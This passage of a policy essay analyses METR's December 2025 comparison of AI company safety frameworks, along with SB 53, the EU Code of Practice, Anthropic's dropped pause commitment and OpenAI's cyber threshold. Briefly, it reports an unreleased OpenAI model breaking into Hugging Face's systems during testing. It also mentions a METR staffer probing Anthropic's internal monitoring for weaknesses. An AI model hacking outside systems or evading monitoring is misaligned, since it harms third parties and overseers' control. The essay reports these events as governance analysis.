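Even with the warning, it is unclear what the marks mean. METR judged that one sentence was enough to credit xAI's policy with weight security, and that the word "may" was enough to credit Google DeepMind's with halting development. These are judgments about substance, but readers see only a company's name in a table. Microsoft could truthfully say that METR found all nine elements in its policy, and someone who saw only METR's count would not know that another assessor gave the same policy 19%.

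## Legal duties and rewritten policies (December 2025 to December 2026)

METR published another version of its comparison on 9 December 2025. It checks the same twelve policies for the same nine elements, and the total rises from 84 of 108 possible marks to 89. Meta's policy now has all nine elements, as five others already did in March. Most of the increase comes from policies that had not changed, so the higher total is poor evidence that companies had promised more.

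No additional company had published a policy either. METR counted policies from twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories, again excluding IBM's and Samsung's documents. Ten months after the deadline, it still listed six companies as having published nothing.

### Where the extra marks came from

| Company | Change since March | What METR quotes in December | Revised policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Gains halting deployment | Two test limits that a model must meet before release | Yes |
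| xAI | Gains accountability | Staff responsible for particular risks, whistleblower protections, steps xAI "may" take in an emergency | Yes |
| xAI | Loses evaluation timing | Nothing | Yes |
| Cohere | Gains deployment mitigations | Blocklists, classifiers and human review | No |
| Nvidia | Gains halting development | "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" | No |
| Nvidia | Gains accountability | Risk teams that can intervene in development and product launches | No |
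| Meta | Gains evaluation timing | First tests on an early version of the model | No |

METR's index shows updates only for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Cohere and Meta still describe their documents as first versions in the passages METR quotes. xAI's rewrite therefore accounts for a net gain of one mark, and the other four come from METR reading old text differently. If METR had read the policies this way in March, the total would have been 88 then. In its summary, METR mentions the updated policies and some new legal passages, but not the new readings.

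Nvidia's accountability mark is easy to defend because the company describes separate risk teams with real authority, and SaferAI had scored it higher on governance than Meta or Google DeepMind, which both had the mark in March. Cohere's new mark is more doubtful. Its filters catch unsafe outputs, but it has no capability thresholds that would commit it to stronger filters as its models become more capable.

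xAI gained its accountability mark with the same revision that weakened its promise to notify law enforcement of an imminent threat.

### What the halting marks rest on

xAI's limits are unusually concrete. Before release, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on an internal benchmark that xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI could therefore release a model that lies under pressure 49% of the time.

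The draft that METR quoted in March also included an example limit of 30% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The new passages contain no limit for cyberattacks. xAI relies on its models' refusals instead, because outside testers had found the models less capable than a human professional. METR's mark for halting deployment therefore doesn't cover one of the most common threat models.

Nvidia's mark for halting development has even less support, because in the sentence METR quotes, Nvidia doesn't explain what would make a pause necessary or who would decide. Amazon has no such mark, though it makes a much more specific promise not to release a model above its threshold without adequate safeguards. Someone who saw only the table might conclude that Nvidia is more willing than Amazon to stop building a dangerous model.

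OpenAI kept its marks for halting deployment and halting development after replacing the rules they were based on. Its newer *Preparedness Framework* drops the old ceiling of "medium" risk for release. OpenAI now promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. But its leadership may accept the remaining risk, and the passages METR quotes on halting deployment don't limit how large that risk can be. The rule on development is firmer. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

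Google DeepMind also kept both marks, although METR no longer quotes the sentence about putting work "on hold". METR now quotes examples of when Google DeepMind would consider a model's risk acceptable "for further development or deployment". One example is security at the recommended level, but another is security that matches that of similar models. If competitors protected their weights badly, Google DeepMind could meet the second condition by doing the same.

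Some thresholds became clearer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now state baselines for their weapons thresholds, which they did not do in March. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. Like Anthropic's, these baselines don't change when a competitor releases a more dangerous model. METR's marks don't reflect this improvement because both companies already had credit for thresholds.

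### What the new rules require

In the December version, METR quotes the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 alongside the policies. The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta declined to sign and has to show in some other way that it complies with the EU AI Act. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. METR explains both sets of rules in a guide that it published that month and updated in July.

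| | Seoul commitments | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Signatories with models at or beyond the frontier | Signatories that train a model with more than about 10²⁵ computing operations, with exceptions | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations; for most duties, also revenue above $500 million |
| Thresholds | The company chooses them | The company chooses them, but they must be measurable and include a level the model has not reached | The company describes how it defines and assesses them |
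| Halting | No development or deployment "in the extreme" | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy |
| Outside assessors | Explain their role, "if at all" | Use independent evaluators for new models, unless a model is similarly safe to an earlier one | Describe how the company uses them |
| Enforcement | None | EU AI Office, since August 2026 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

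The Code requires more of companies than SB 53 does. For example, it requires state-of-the-art capability elicitation and an updated report at least every six months on a company's most capable models. METR quotes no passage from SB 53 under capability elicitation or halting development, and under halting deployment it quotes only the duty to review risks when deciding whether to deploy. Judging by those passages, a company could comply with SB 53 without promising to halt development or deployment.

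SB 53 improves on Seoul mainly by requiring companies to follow the policies they publish. This makes the wording of a policy matter more and gives companies a reason to keep it loose. A developer can break the law by carrying on if its policy promises a pause, but not if the policy says only that it "may" pause. The maximum fine for one violation is also small, at less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to face it.

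Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) makes a similar criticism. It finds that SB 53 secures disclosure of intentions, but that demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance are needed. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required audits and prohibited some deployments, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Other states have since gone somewhat further. From January 2027, New York will require more detailed frameworks than California does. From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to METR, the Illinois auditors will check whether a company followed the required procedures, including its own framework, but not whether its models are safe. That would fill a gap in METR's comparison, which doesn't cover whether companies keep their promises.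 CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus among such laws on requiring companies to implement and publish safety frameworks. This is close to what METR hoped for in 2023, when it described voluntary policies as practice for regulation.

### How SB 53 has worked so far

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing SB 53, in November 2026. It presents the law as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

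The Carnegie report calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and credits it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. But it finds that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. It also says the state will have to decide early in implementation how detailed a company's framework must be. That decision is directly relevant to METR's marks, because if California accepts very general descriptions, a sentence like Nvidia's could satisfy the law as easily as it satisfied METR.

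In the summer of 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed bill, called that a mistake.

On 18 November, California's government recommended in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations are not law. METR has never had a common standard to measure policies against, but future comparisons could use one if California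 adopts the recommendations.

### Anthropic gives up its commitment to pause

The December comparison was out of date within three months. METR had quoted version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which included a promise to pause training, but version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Firstpost, an Indian news site, reported that Anthropic had removed the requirement to pause or delay training when a model's abilities exceeded the company's safety controls. Anthropic told Business Insider that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause", and cited stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

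In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call this the policy's most significant update yet. The new version is built around recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", and Risk Reports, with rules for external review of the reports. The AI Safety Levels, which organised the first version, are now covered only by notes in an appendix.

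Anthropic's reasons resemble the exception for dangerous rivals in METR's original proposal, but METR meant it as an exception to a commitment to pause. Anthropic gave up that commitment, though it added an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will instead rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He also credits the earlier policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own. Anthropic says it rewrote the policy to keep what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

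METR has not published marks for version 3.0, so any update to the table is an inference. By METR's definitions, Anthropic would probably lose both halting marks, because they were based on promises it has withdrawn. It should keep the mark for accountability, and the rules on external review may strengthen its policy there. It should also keep the mark for updates, since Anthropic records four more revisions by 8 July. The mark for capability thresholds is uncertain because the levels have moved to an appendix.

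Anthropic signed the Code of Practice, so it must still follow a form of halting condition in Europe. Under the passage METR quotes, signatories may continue developing or releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic makes that judgment itself, but the EU AI Office can now enforce the rules. The commitment to stop may therefore last longer in regulation than in the voluntary policy where it began.

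### OpenAI reaches its highest threshold

OpenAI had written in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the "Critical" level. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

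OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause gives limited practical support to OpenAI's mark for halting development, since pausing one run is less than halting further development, and OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra was Critical. The 2025 text clearly justifies the mark, but whether OpenAI keeps it depends on what the rewritten framework requires at the Critical level.

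OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, with risk tiers for the four risks in the Code of Practice: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. METR's comparison covers only the Preparedness Framework, which does not track manipulation, so its table of threat models now omits OpenAI's tiers for that risk.

METR's marks for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on the companies' 2025 policies. Meta's explicit promises to stop development and withhold a release support its marks for halting both development and deployment. xAI's test limits support its mark for halting deployment, but only for the risks they cover. Google DeepMind's mark for halting development has the weakest support of these, because it depends on reading a list of acceptable cases as a promise to stop in all others.

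In June 2026, the December edition of METR's comparison was still current. It quoted version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and credited Anthropic with both halting conditions, although METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.1 by then.

### METR's work inside the companies

In 2026 METR did more to assess what companies do, using access that outsiders lack. As part of this work, it produced its Frontier Risk Report and reviewed two of Anthropic's own risk reports, including the section on automated research in the February 2026 report. A METR staff member also spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

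This work lets METR answer questions that it can't answer by comparing policies, but it also makes METR more dependent on the companies' cooperation. METR discloses its pilot risk assessments, its free use of the companies' models, and its technical assistance to the European AI Office, which enforces the EU rules. It also offers to help companies that are considering a policy, and has written an *Example Safety and Security Framework* for them. The title uses the Code's name for the document that signatories must produce.

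METR therefore advises companies on their policies, compares those policies, reviews how one of the companies manages its risks and assists a regulator. It could lose access if it judged a company harshly, and a company that followed its example framework would probably do well on its list. METR's reporting of vulnerabilities at Anthropic is some evidence that it will publish unwelcome findings. The conflict of interest is also less serious for the comparisons than for the reviews, because anyone can check METR's marks against the passages it quotes, as the cases of Nvidia and xAI show. Readers of a review based on confidential material have to trust METR's account of what it saw.
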